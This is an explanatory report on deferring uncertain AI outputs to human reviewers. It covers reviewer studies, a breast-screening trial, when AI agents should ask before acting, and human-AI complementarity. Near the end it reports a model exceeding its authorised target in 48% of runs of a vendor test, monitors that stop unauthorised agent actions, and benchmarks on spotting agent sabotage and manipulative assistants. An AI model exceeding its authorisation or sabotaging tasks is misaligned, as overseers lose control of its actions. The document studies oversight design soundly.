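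Offering a bonus did not help much either. Some raters could double their pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Without assistance, accuracy was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference well within chance. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still followed its errors. Every form of assistance also made raters slower, so a team with fixed hours would review fewer cases.

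### Second opinions and practice

The ten groups produced too few ratings per sentence for a majority vote, so Jain and colleagues ran the evidence display again with 264 people. Individually, these raters were right on 75.1% of the deferred sentences, and their majority vote was right on 84.5%. The gain identity gives 0.146 × (84.5 − 60.5) = 3.5 points, close to the measured rise from 87.7% to 91.3%.

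Voting therefore added 9.4 points on the deferred sentences, more than the 6 points that evidence had added for individual raters. If five raters who are each right 75% of the time made independent errors, their majority would be right 90% of the time, so some of their errors were shared. Collecting extra opinions may still be a better use of spare reviewer hours than deferring more sentences, because in a later round the best cut-off was never above 0.75, whatever assistance raters had.

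Some raters had more practice because people from the earlier rounds could take part again, so the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% is not purely an effect of evidence. In a third wave with the same pool, unassisted raters were right on 74.1% of the deferred sentences, up from 67.3%. Showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, were right on 70.0%, significantly less often than unassisted raters.

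With majority votes from these practised raters, the whole system was right 90.3% of the time without assistance, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the full output. The unassisted figure is only a percentage point below the study's best result, although it uses fewer votes per sentence. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, but weaker raters may also have been less likely to return. Either way, the display that works best for a new review team may be useless or harmful for the same team a few months later.

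### Telling reviewers that the AI deferred

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of telling people two simpler things, that the AI had deferred a case and what it had predicted. Participants had to decide whether a photograph from an automatic wildlife camera contained an animal. Each of the 198 participants judged 80 photographs that the AI had deferred, 20 with each combination of the two messages. Two of the figures below are approximate because they are derived from the averages the researchers report.

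| | Not told that the AI deferred | Told that the AI deferred |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's prediction hidden** | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| **AI's prediction shown** | about 56% | about 59% |

Telling people that the AI had deferred made them more accurate, and showing them its prediction made them less accurate. The researchers think the message about deferral made people concentrate harder, but they did not measure how long people spent on each photograph. People agreed with the AI more often when they could see its prediction, especially when they were unsure themselves.

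The harm came from an imbalance like the one in the fact-checking study. Compared with people who saw no message, people who saw only the AI's prediction gained 5.1 points on the photographs where it was right and lost 8.7 where it was wrong. Their accuracy on the wrong ones was 41.9%, worse than guessing. Psychologists call this tendency to accept a machine's output too readily automation bias. It does limited damage on a random sample of cases because the machine is usually right, but a deferral rule selects the cases where the machine is likely to be wrong.

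The experiment also shows that reviewers can add little when they find the same cases hard as the AI does. When the AI's prediction was hidden, people were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the AI got right and on 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than chance. The researchers had chosen equal numbers of each, but the AI was right on 57.7% of all deferred photographs, so people would be right on about 0.577 × 66.3 + 0.423 × 50.5 = 60% of them. That is a gain of two points over the AI on the 1% of photographs that the system deferred, or 0.02 points overall.

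The participants did much worse than old records had suggested. The researchers designed the deferral rule using labels from volunteers who were individually right on 96.1% of photographs. Those volunteers may have been more skilled than the participants, and their average came mostly from easy photographs. Bondi and colleagues do not expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks or for more expert reviewers. But in a small check, two experts who worked with these photographs also did better when they knew that the AI had deferred.

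### The mix of cases in the queue

A deferral rule also changes the mix of cases reviewers see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, 3.2% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred 10% of cases, those cases included 38% to 48% of the collapsed lungs. If the test images had the same mix as the training images, collapsed lungs would make up 12% to 16% of the reviewers' queue, four or five times their share of the full workload.

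The cases sent to people can also be mostly of one type. In a set of galaxy photographs, the researchers removed most examples of one type from the training data, and that type then made up about 90% of the cases that two of the three methods deferred.

In one experiment, 226 participants each sorted 150 deferred galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. One group saw equal numbers of each type, another saw 90% smooth galaxies, and the third saw 90% non-smooth. Accuracy was 75% in the balanced group, compared with 65% and 66% in the unbalanced ones, because people did worse on whichever type was more common. They identified smooth galaxies correctly 62% of the time when these made up 90% of the queue, 72% when they made up half and 79% when they made up 10%.

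Despite these averages, the statistical test of overall accuracy found no difference between the groups, because it gives both types equal weight and the higher accuracy on the rare type cancels the lower accuracy on the common one. A review desk handles far more of the common type, so its reviewers would make more errors.

Pesenti and colleagues think the cause is the test-taker's effect. A student who has answered "B" five times in a row may start to doubt the next "B", because the pattern does not look random. In the two unbalanced groups, the longer people had given the same answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched. This analysis was exploratory, and participants got no feedback and were not told the mix. The researchers suggest telling reviewers that their queue may be lopsided as an easy remedy, but they did not test it.

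The result contrasts with the better-known prevalence effect, in which people who search for rare targets miss more of them. According to Pesenti and colleagues' summary, the effect appears when targets make up no more than about a tenth of the items, and studies have found it in newly trained airport screeners and in breast cancer screening. The results may differ because a screener has to find a small object that may not be there, whereas a person classifying galaxies only has to label an object that fills the picture.

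Checking long answers or code for mistakes is more like searching a suitcase than sorting galaxies. If the prevalence effect applies, and reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare, targeted review also helps them by raising the share of errors in what they read. The same effect makes random audits of accepted cases harder, because few of those cases contain errors. An organisation can estimate how many errors its auditors miss by adding cases with known errors to the sample. If auditors find 15 of 20 planted errors, it can estimate that they miss about a quarter of the real ones.

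### Fatigue

Research on deferral often assumes that reviewers get worse as they tire, but little of it measures this in real reviewers. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system that counts how many cases a reviewer has handled and adjusts its deferrals accordingly. Their reviewers were simulated. In one version, a reviewer starts at 80% accuracy, warms up to 95% and then declines towards 50%, with no recovery until the next session.

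At every level of coverage, the system beat deferral methods that ignored fatigue, but the tests assumed that reviewers' accuracy falls with workload. The results show that such a system can exploit a decline if there is one, but they don't establish that real reviewers follow the assumed curves. The paper also cites a radiologist who made a serious misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual number, but one incident cannot show how accuracy changes with workload.

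Measurements of how real people's accuracy changes as they work are mixed. In the records Mou and colleagues used, annotators' accuracy changed over a session. In the galaxy study, accuracy was the same in the first, second and third blocks of 50 images, but the researchers had kept the task short to avoid fatigue, so this is weak evidence about a full working day. An organisation can measure how its own reviewers' accuracy changes by spreading cases with known answers evenly through their shifts.

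### A large trial in breast screening

The strongest evidence that an AI score can direct expert attention in real work comes from a Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for cancer detection and workload.

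In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of scans received each score. One radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to read the scan first and turn the marks on at the end.

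| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings, and radiologists found 29% more cancers without a significant rise in false alarms. The last three rows come from the trial's final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is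 the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

The interval-cancer rate is the best check on automation bias in this trial. If low scores had made radiologists careless, more cancers would have been found later. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore rules out a large increase in missed cancers but does not show a decrease.

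The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Some of the other 65 may be due to chance, and some may be cancers that would otherwise have been found at a later screening, or never. Hernström and colleagues report that the additional invasive cancers were mostly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This suggests earlier detection, but two years of follow-up cannot show how many women benefited.

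### How far the trial transfers

MASAI tested using an AI score to decide how many radiologists should read a scan. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the AI's coverage, as this report defines it, was zero. The trial therefore supports matching human effort to a score, as Raghu and colleagues proposed, but gives no direct evidence about releasing high-confidence output unread. CoDoC, the deferral method for finished diagnostic models, lets the AI decide some cases, but its results come from past records.

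The score also estimated the risk of cancer, not confidence in the AI's answer. In screening, risk and confidence scores select similar cases because cancer is so rare. Even if every cancer that screening found in the AI group had scored 10, only about 6% of the women with that score would have had cancer, so a high score marks the cases where "no cancer" is least certain. In work where false positives and false negatives are about equally harmful, the two scores would select different cases.

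The trial can't separate the effect of assigning fewer readers from the effect of the marks on the images. Radiologists may have found more cancers because of the marks, while the scores reduced their work. An expert comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*, notes that the trial covered one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and radiologists with moderate to high experience. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes two other prospective studies with broadly similar findings. In one, replacing one of two radiologists with AI did not reduce detection, and in the other, AI support raised detection by 13.8% where a single radiologist normally reads each scan. The review advises against pooling the three studies because they addressed different questions.

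A new version of the software can change who gets a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a commercial system on past Norwegian scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1%. Both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of these cancers, which radiologists had originally missed, would have gone to a single reader, so the AI's score is weakest on the cases where people most need help.

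In breast screening, biopsies and cancer registries eventually show which scans the radiologists misread. Most oversight of AI lacks this feedback. A team that reviews legal advice or an AI agent's plans may never learn which of its approvals were wrong, and would need to pay for independent checks to run a comparable trial.

### Design choices

The evidence best supports hiding the AI's verdict on deferred cases, at least until the reviewer has reached their own. In two experiments on different tasks, seeing the AI's verdicts or predictions pulled people towards its errors. Reviewers can still use the AI's search results and quotations. The MASAI trial's instructions were to read first and then turn on the AI's marks. This is a practical way to use a stronger form of help, although the trial did not compare that order with any other.

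Where an error would be serious, an organisation should consider paying for several independent opinions on each case before it sends more cases to review. It should collect the opinions separately, because reviewers who discuss a case first can talk each other into the same mistake. Two or three opinions are more realistic than the five or six in the fact-checking study, and a team can measure how much each extra opinion adds by comparing the accuracy of votes of different sizes on cases with known answers.

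Reviewers should also know that the system deferred the case because it was unsure. Telling them takes no effort, but the evidence that it helps is a single experiment with a gain of 3.5 points. Telling them roughly what mix of cases to expect is just as easy but still untested.

None of these settings should be permanent. A team can give a small random share of deferred cases to reviewers without assistance, include some cases with known answers, and compare assisted and unassisted results every few months. If unassisted reviewers do just as well, the assistance is only slowing them down. The results also give a current estimate of reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases, which the deferral rule needs and which can't be inferred from their accuracy on ordinary cases.

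## When an AI agent should stop and ask

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending email or changing a database. It works in many steps, most of which build on earlier ones. A model that answers a single question can pass the whole case to a person, but an agent has to decide at every step whether to carry on or ask someone. Each question it asks interrupts a person and may hold up the work.

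Small doubts also add up. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being right, and one mistake spoils the task, the chance of completing it is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

An agent that looks reliable at every step would then fail one task in three.

### From steps to whole tasks

Multiplying the confidence at each step assumes that mistakes at different steps are independent. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of success, the chance of a run without mistakes could be as low as 60%, if no run contains two mistakes, or as high as 98%, if the mistakes all fall in the same runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives an example in which two steps depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so 50% confidence is calibrated for both, and multiplying gives 25% for the task. But the true chance is 50% if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one needs heads and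 the other tails.

Multiplying the success probabilities of individual steps gives too pessimistic an estimate of an agent's chance of completing a task, because an early mistake often causes later ones and because the agent can notice a failed step and try again.

A single score for the whole task would avoid the multiplication, but agents give a poor one until they have almost finished. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models research hard questions with a search engine and state their confidence at each step. At the end of a run, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the signals they tested exceeded 0.60, and at 90% of the way all were still below 0.70.

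They attribute this partly to changes of direction. On one set of web-browsing questions, 87% of runs contained at least one, with an average of 8.5 per run. Confidence stated before the last change had little relation to the final result, because it applied to a line of search the agent later dropped. One agent that found the right answer had stated 55% confidence three steps earlier.

Li and colleagues recommend waiting for the final score and using it to decide whether to start again. That suits web research, where a failed run wastes only time and compute, but an agent that can delete files needs to know whether each action is right before taking it. Their study measured predictions of the final outcome, so it doesn't show how well confidence predicts whether a single action is right.

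### The cost of asking

Chow's rule also works for a single step. An agent should ask when the expected cost of acting wrongly exceeds the cost of asking, or

$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

where p is the chance that the action is right. The cost c of a question covers the person's time, the interruption and the wait. The loss L from a wrong action includes redoing any later steps that relied on it.

Suppose a manager wants an agent to clear out her old customer records. The agent is 95% sure it has picked the right ones, and asking her a question costs £3.

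| Action | Cost if wrong | Expected cost of acting | Decision | Confidence needed to act without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the records to an archive | £10 to move them back | £0.50 | Act | 70% |
| Delete them permanently | £2,000 to rebuild them | £100 | Ask | 99.85% |

No confidence score described so far is accurate enough to tell 99.85% from 99%. An agent should therefore ask before any high-stakes action that it can't undo, whatever its score. It can also archive the records now and ask about deletion later, which lowers the stakes without interrupting anyone.

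The rule simplifies the choice by comparing asking now with never asking. The agent's next step may settle the doubt without a question. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) calculates thresholds for when a weaker model should call on a stronger one. In simulation, the best threshold differed from the one calculated without considering later chances to ask. The method failed when the weaker model's estimate of its own success was poorly calibrated.

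*ReDAct* (2026) also sends uncertain actions to a larger model instead of a person. Asking that model costs less than asking a person, but it can't determine what the manager meant by "old". *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) warns that intervening at every step can disrupt runs that would have succeeded.

### KnowNo

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced KnowNo, a method that decides when a robot directed by a language model should ask for help. They believe it was the first use of conformal prediction for planning with language models. In their example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The robot then takes four steps:

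1. The language model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model's token probabilities for the five letters serve as scores.
3. The system keeps every option that scores at or above a cut-off.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks the person to choose, and the person can also stop it.

The cut-off comes from 400 situations in which the right action is known. For a target success rate of 85%, the basic method sorts the scores of the right actions from highest to lowest and takes the 341st, because 0.85 × 401 rounds up to 341. Ren and colleagues make the cut-off slightly stricter, so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability for the 400 situations collected.

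The method also accounts for errors that compound over several steps. For each task, it takes the lowest score that the model gave to a correct action at any step, and it uses these task-level scores to set the cut-off. A target of 75% then applies to whole tasks, however many steps they have.

With that target, a real robot arm sorted three food items according to a simulated person's preferences. It completed 74% of 50 tasks, compared with 38% for a robot that never asked, but it asked for help in 58% of steps and 92% of tasks. The robot asks more often when its confidence score is less reliable. On a set of kitchen tasks, the method asked for help 67% of the time with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5, which favoured the answer options labelled D and E.

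The guarantee depends on the person always answering correctly and the robot having an accurate description of the objects around it. KnowNo also applies the same cut-off however serious an error would be, whether the robot is choosing a side of the table for a toy block or putting metal in a microwave. A user could set a stricter cut-off for dangerous actions, but would need enough labelled examples of them.

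### Doubts about the goal

Most of the doubts in KnowNo's tests are about what the person wants, so the agent should ask whoever gave the instruction. An agent can often settle a doubt about facts itself by opening a file or running a test. If the doubt comes from an unreliable tool, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* recommends verifying the result or querying the tool again. If the doubt comes from an earlier mistake, the agent should go back and replan.

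Users sometimes have the missing facts. *Asking What Matters* (2026) gave agents software tasks with details left out and let them question a simulated user before starting. Information about errors had the strongest association with success, followed by implementation details and the user's system set-up. Abstract descriptions of the goal contributed less. For a software bug, "What error message did you see?" may therefore be a better question than "What are you trying to achieve?" Asking more questions eventually stopped helping because the extra answers added irrelevant information.

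The number of questions is also a poor measure of whether an agent asks at the right time. An agent that always asked would catch every vague instruction but also question the user needlessly about every clear one. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it was right about whether to ask on 84% of vague and clear instructions combined. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed substantially in how often they were right about whether to ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes a benchmark, HiL-Bench, that penalises both unnecessary and missed questions.

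### What developers report

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex goals, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. The table lists the most common reasons.

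| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostics or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
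| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About half of Claude's stops were about what the user wanted, counting those to offer a choice or clarify a request. Users supplied context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. These interruptions are the closest thing in the data to questions Claude should have asked, although Claude may have had no sign that anything was missing.

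We would expect an agent with some sense of its own uncertainty to ask more on harder tasks, as Claude did. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The company was also measuring its own product, and Claude classified the reasons for stopping. Privacy rules kept staff from reading the conversations to check.

Anthropic also estimates that 0.8% of the actions taken through its public API were irreversible (emailing a customer, for example). If so, an agent that asked before every irreversible action would ask about eight questions per 1,000 actions, which seems a small burden. The estimate is based on individual actions, so it could miss harm that builds up over a series of them.

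*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, describes a policy close to the cost rule. The model fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, it can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply, which avoids much of the delay. If nobody replies, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for an answer before making consequential decisions.

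The announcement reports that in OpenAI's own test with a difficult or impossible task, Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time. Staying within a clear limit is a different skill from noticing that an instruction is unclear, and the announcement doesn't report how often Astra asks or how often it waits when it should.

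OpenAI also uses separate classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop anything that may be unauthorised. ChatGPT or Codex may then ask the user to review the action. OpenAI says these checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The checks are still useful because an agent that is confident in an unauthorised action has no reason to ask about it.

### Approval fatigue

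If an agent asks for permission too often, people may start approving requests without reading them. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, four of them harmful. If it asks about all 200, the user skims the requests and catches one harmful action. If it asks only about the ten riskiest, and three of those are harmful, a user who reads carefully enough to catch 80% of harmful actions stops 2.4 on average. When deciding whether to ask, an agent should consider how much attention the question will take away from later ones.

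Anthropic's data are consistent with approval fatigue but don't prove it. By default, Claude Code requires users to approve each action. New users turned on automatic approval for everything in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting 5% of turns to interrupting about 9%. Anthropic attributes these changes to experienced users watching the work and stepping in when needed instead of approving each step. The data don't show whether users read the requests they approved, or whether their interruptions prevented any harm. A company could find out by planting harmful requests in a test and counting how many users refuse.

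People had some involvement in 87% of API actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic argues that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in less friction, but the argument is reasonable as long as agents still have to ask before taking high-stakes actions they can't undo.

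### Testing the agent together with its reviewers

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a paper from the AI data company Scale AI, test an agent and its human review as one system. The name READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. If the agent keeps a share C of cases and is right on a fraction a of them, and reviewers are right on a fraction h of the rest, the accuracy of the whole system is

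$$R = C\,a + (1-C)\,h$$

The confidence cut-off that needs the least review is chosen on half of the test cases, then tested unchanged on the other half. The system qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its accuracy reaches the target.

A test of this method covered 16 AI systems that audited patient records, with 750 cases and a target of 76%. The table shows four of the systems. The last column gives the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each system would still qualify.

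| System | Accuracy alone | AUROC of stated confidence | Cases sent to review | Accuracy with review | Reviewer accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 81% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 10.9% | 76.2% | Cannot qualify |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.56 | 100% | 90.0% | 76% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 are almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more review because its confidence scores are a poorer guide to its errors. GLM-5.2 narrowly beats the target on average but fails the stricter test because its lower bound is 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and the only cut-off that met the requirement sent every case to a person.

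Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers are right on 90% of the cases they receive, but nobody reviewed the cases in their experiment. The fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study were well below 90% on deferred cases, even when they voted. If reviewers were right 75% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 would still qualify with its cut-off, but GPT-5.4 would not.

The experiment also tests only review at the end of a task, when researchers can replay the same recorded run with different cut-offs. A question partway through changes what the agent does next, so testing each policy for asking requires new runs, which Chatrath and colleagues leave to future work. Their results apply to an agent whose finished report a doctor can still reject, but not to one that can delete records halfway through a task.

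## Deferral to people who are less accurate than the AI

As AI systems improve, more organisations will have reviewers who are less accurate than the AI they check, but deferring to those reviewers can still help. The fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on its least confident sentences, so the two together did better than either alone. Researchers call this complementarity. The maximum gain depends on how often people are right where the AI is wrong.

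### The most that routing can add

Sending a case to a person changes the result only if one of the two would get it right and the other would get it wrong. It removes an error if only the person is right and adds one if only the AI is right. The gain identity, the share sent to people times the difference in accuracy, can therefore be written as

$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{P}(\text{sent, only person right}) - \mathbb{P}(\text{sent, only AI right})$$

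The gain is largest when the system sends every case of the first kind and none of the second:

$$\text{gain} \le \mathbb{P}(\text{AI wrong, person right})$$

This upper limit is the complementarity ceiling. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured it on a broad mix of questions and found that it was 8.9% of items. On their test set the AI was right 68.9% of the time and people 49.9%. If the 8.9% holds for the same items, the other shares follow by subtraction:

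| | People right | People wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 41.0% | 27.9% | 68.9% |
| **AI wrong** | 8.9% | 22.2% | 31.1% |
| **Total** | 49.9% | 50.1% | 100% |

Perfect routing would raise accuracy from 68.9% to 77.8%. But items that only the AI gets right are about three times as common as items that only people get right, so sending people a random sample to review would lower accuracy. Deferral matches the AI's own accuracy only if the confidence score improves that ratio at least threefold among the items sent to people.

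A score that identified every AI error would reach the ceiling without any estimate of the reviewers' skill. It would send them 31.1% of all items. They would get 8.9% of all items right, but their effort on the other 22.2% would be wasted because they get those wrong too. Predicting where reviewers do well would avoid most of that wasted effort but could not raise the ceiling.

The ceiling is low partly because the same items are hard for both people and the AI. If their errors had been independent within each set of questions, people would have been right and the AI wrong on about 12% of items.

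### Xu and colleagues' experiment

Rishub Jain, a lead author of the fact-checking study, also directed this one. The researchers collected 1,886 items from nine existing sets. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered each item 20 times, and its most common answer counted as its verdict. To measure its confidence, the researchers averaged the confidence it stated in the responses that gave that verdict, then recalibrated the average with isotonic regression.

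The human answers came from 420 people recruited through Prolific, who could search the web and use AI tools but could not rely on AI alone. The researchers took a majority vote of up to three people per item. They dropped one set of factual questions because the AI got 98.3% of them right, which left 1,586 items. They used 634 of these to recalibrate the scores and choose cut-offs, and tested the result on the other 952.

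| Set | Task | Test items | People | AI | Items gained by routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench | Reasoning puzzles | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 0 |
| QuALITY | Questions about long stories | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 0 |
| FACTS Search | Facts that take a web search to find | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Specialist academic questions | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 0 |
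| SHADE-Arena | Spotting sabotage by an AI agent | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 0 |
| Hidden Agenda | Spotting a manipulative assistant | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 0 |
| Web of Lies | Spotting a dishonest assistant | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 0 |

The researchers tried three routing rules. One used a cut-off on the AI's confidence, and the other two also used people's stated confidence in their own answers. The best rule scored 69.3%, which was 0.4 percentage points above the AI alone, or four items out of 952. Three of those four were in FACTS Search. The rules chose the AI's answer on 93% to 99% of items.

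### The least confident items

Xu and colleagues also looked at the items where the AI was least confident, about a tenth of each set and a fifth of BIG-Bench. On the 122 of these in the test set, the AI was right 37.7% of the time. Individual people were right 28.4% of the time, but their majority vote was right 35.2% of the time, which was not statistically significantly different from the AI.

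On the 122 least confident items, the AI and the people were both right on 24, only the AI on 22, only the people on 19, and neither on 57. Across the whole test set, there were about three items that only the AI got right for every one that only people got right. Low confidence therefore pointed towards the cases where people could help, but sending them all 122 would still have produced three fewer right answers than keeping the AI's answers.

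This low-confidence group also contained just 19 of the items that only people got right. If the 8.9% ceiling holds for the test set, there were about 85 such items, so roughly three-quarters of them were outside the group.

Calibration was not the main problem, although Xu and colleagues suggest that improving it would help. After recalibration, the AI's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.077. The main problem was that the score did not pick out which items within each set a person should answer. One version of the score reached an AUROC of 0.80 on the least confident items from all the sets together, but part of that probably comes from differences between the sets. In the test portion, for example, the AI was wrong on all 11 items from Humanity's Last Exam and right on six of the seven from Hidden Agenda, so a score could rank these items well just by separating the two sets.

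### Limits and the contrast with fact-checking

The study could not reliably detect an effect as small as the one it found. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,500 items to detect a gain like the one in the fact-checking study, but the test set had only 952. They also calculated that if the true gain were the 0.4 points they observed, a study like this would have a 5.4% chance of finding a significant result. The data are compatible with either a small gain or none.

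The people in the study were not experts and spent about three minutes on each item, which is very little for graduate-level chemistry or a long story. Specialists could raise the ceiling considerably on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. But the study tested only one model, and a stronger one would probably leave fewer errors for people to correct. The questions were public, so GPT-5-mini may have seen some of them in training. The right answer to every GPQA question was the first option, which may have affected both the people's scores and the model's.

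The ceiling on the gain from deferral includes lucky guesses. In SHADE-Arena, people judging whether an AI agent's behaviour was suspicious were right 42.2% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Coin tosses would give the right answer on half of the AI's errors, or 21% of the items. No routing rule can identify lucky guesses in advance, so the achievable gain is smaller than the ceiling.

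The fact-checking study found a gain of 1.6 points, four times as large, for several likely reasons. Its raters' majority vote was only 7 points less accurate than the AI, compared with 19 points here. The AI had been built for that one task, and its confidence score tracked its accuracy fairly closely. The fact-checking study also didn't test its cut-offs on new items, as Xu and colleagues did.

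The results agree better on similar tasks. FACTS Search is the set closest to fact-checking, and routing raised accuracy there from 86.7% to 88.3%, also a gain of 1.6 points. On the 20 items where the AI was least confident, people were right nine times and the AI six times. This sample is tiny, but it suggests that complementarity depends on the task, which an average over eight tasks hides. An organisation can measure its own ceiling on this gain by having reviewers answer a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers, and counting how often they are right where the AI is wrong.

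### When a person makes every decision

Most experiments on people working with AI do not use deferral. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision.

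The researchers compared each human-AI combination with whichever of the two was better alone. They measured the difference as Hedges' g, which expresses a gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, the combinations did worse than the better party (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), although they did better than people alone (g = 0.64). The combination outperformed both when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54).

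Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. When classifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and people with the AI's help 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

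This is strong evidence against letting a less accurate person overrule the AI on every case, but weak evidence about deferral, where people decide only the doubtful cases. Only three of the experiments divided parts of the task between people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether this helps. Most of the experiments also predate today's language models.

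A later reanalysis of the same 74 papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argues that the average is too pessimistic because few experiments let people learn. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better when participants found out whether their decisions had been right. Explanations of the AI's answers were associated with gains when participants got this feedback and losses when they did not. These comparisons are between studies that may differ in other ways, and the researchers call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Review desks seldom learn whether their decisions were right, so they resemble the less successful experiments. An organisation that already mixes cases with known answers into reviewers' work could show them how they did on those cases.

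### Why deferral may keep its use

Jain and colleagues expect people to remain useful to oversight even after AI raters overtake them on average. One reason is that AI abilities are uneven, so a system can be better overall but unexpectedly worse on some kinds of problem. Xu and colleagues found signs of this when they read the items on which people and the AI disagreed. In FACTS Search, all 12 items that only people got right needed a single lookup, such as finding the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve produced. The AI did better on questions that chained several facts. In Hidden Agenda, people noticed an assistant steering a conversation towards getting someone's email address, while the AI noticed suspicious links.

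These patterns suggest routing by type of case as well as by confidence. For example, conversations that ask for personal information could go to people even when the AI is confident. But the researchers found the patterns in a small number of items, after seeing the results, so such a rule would need testing on new cases.

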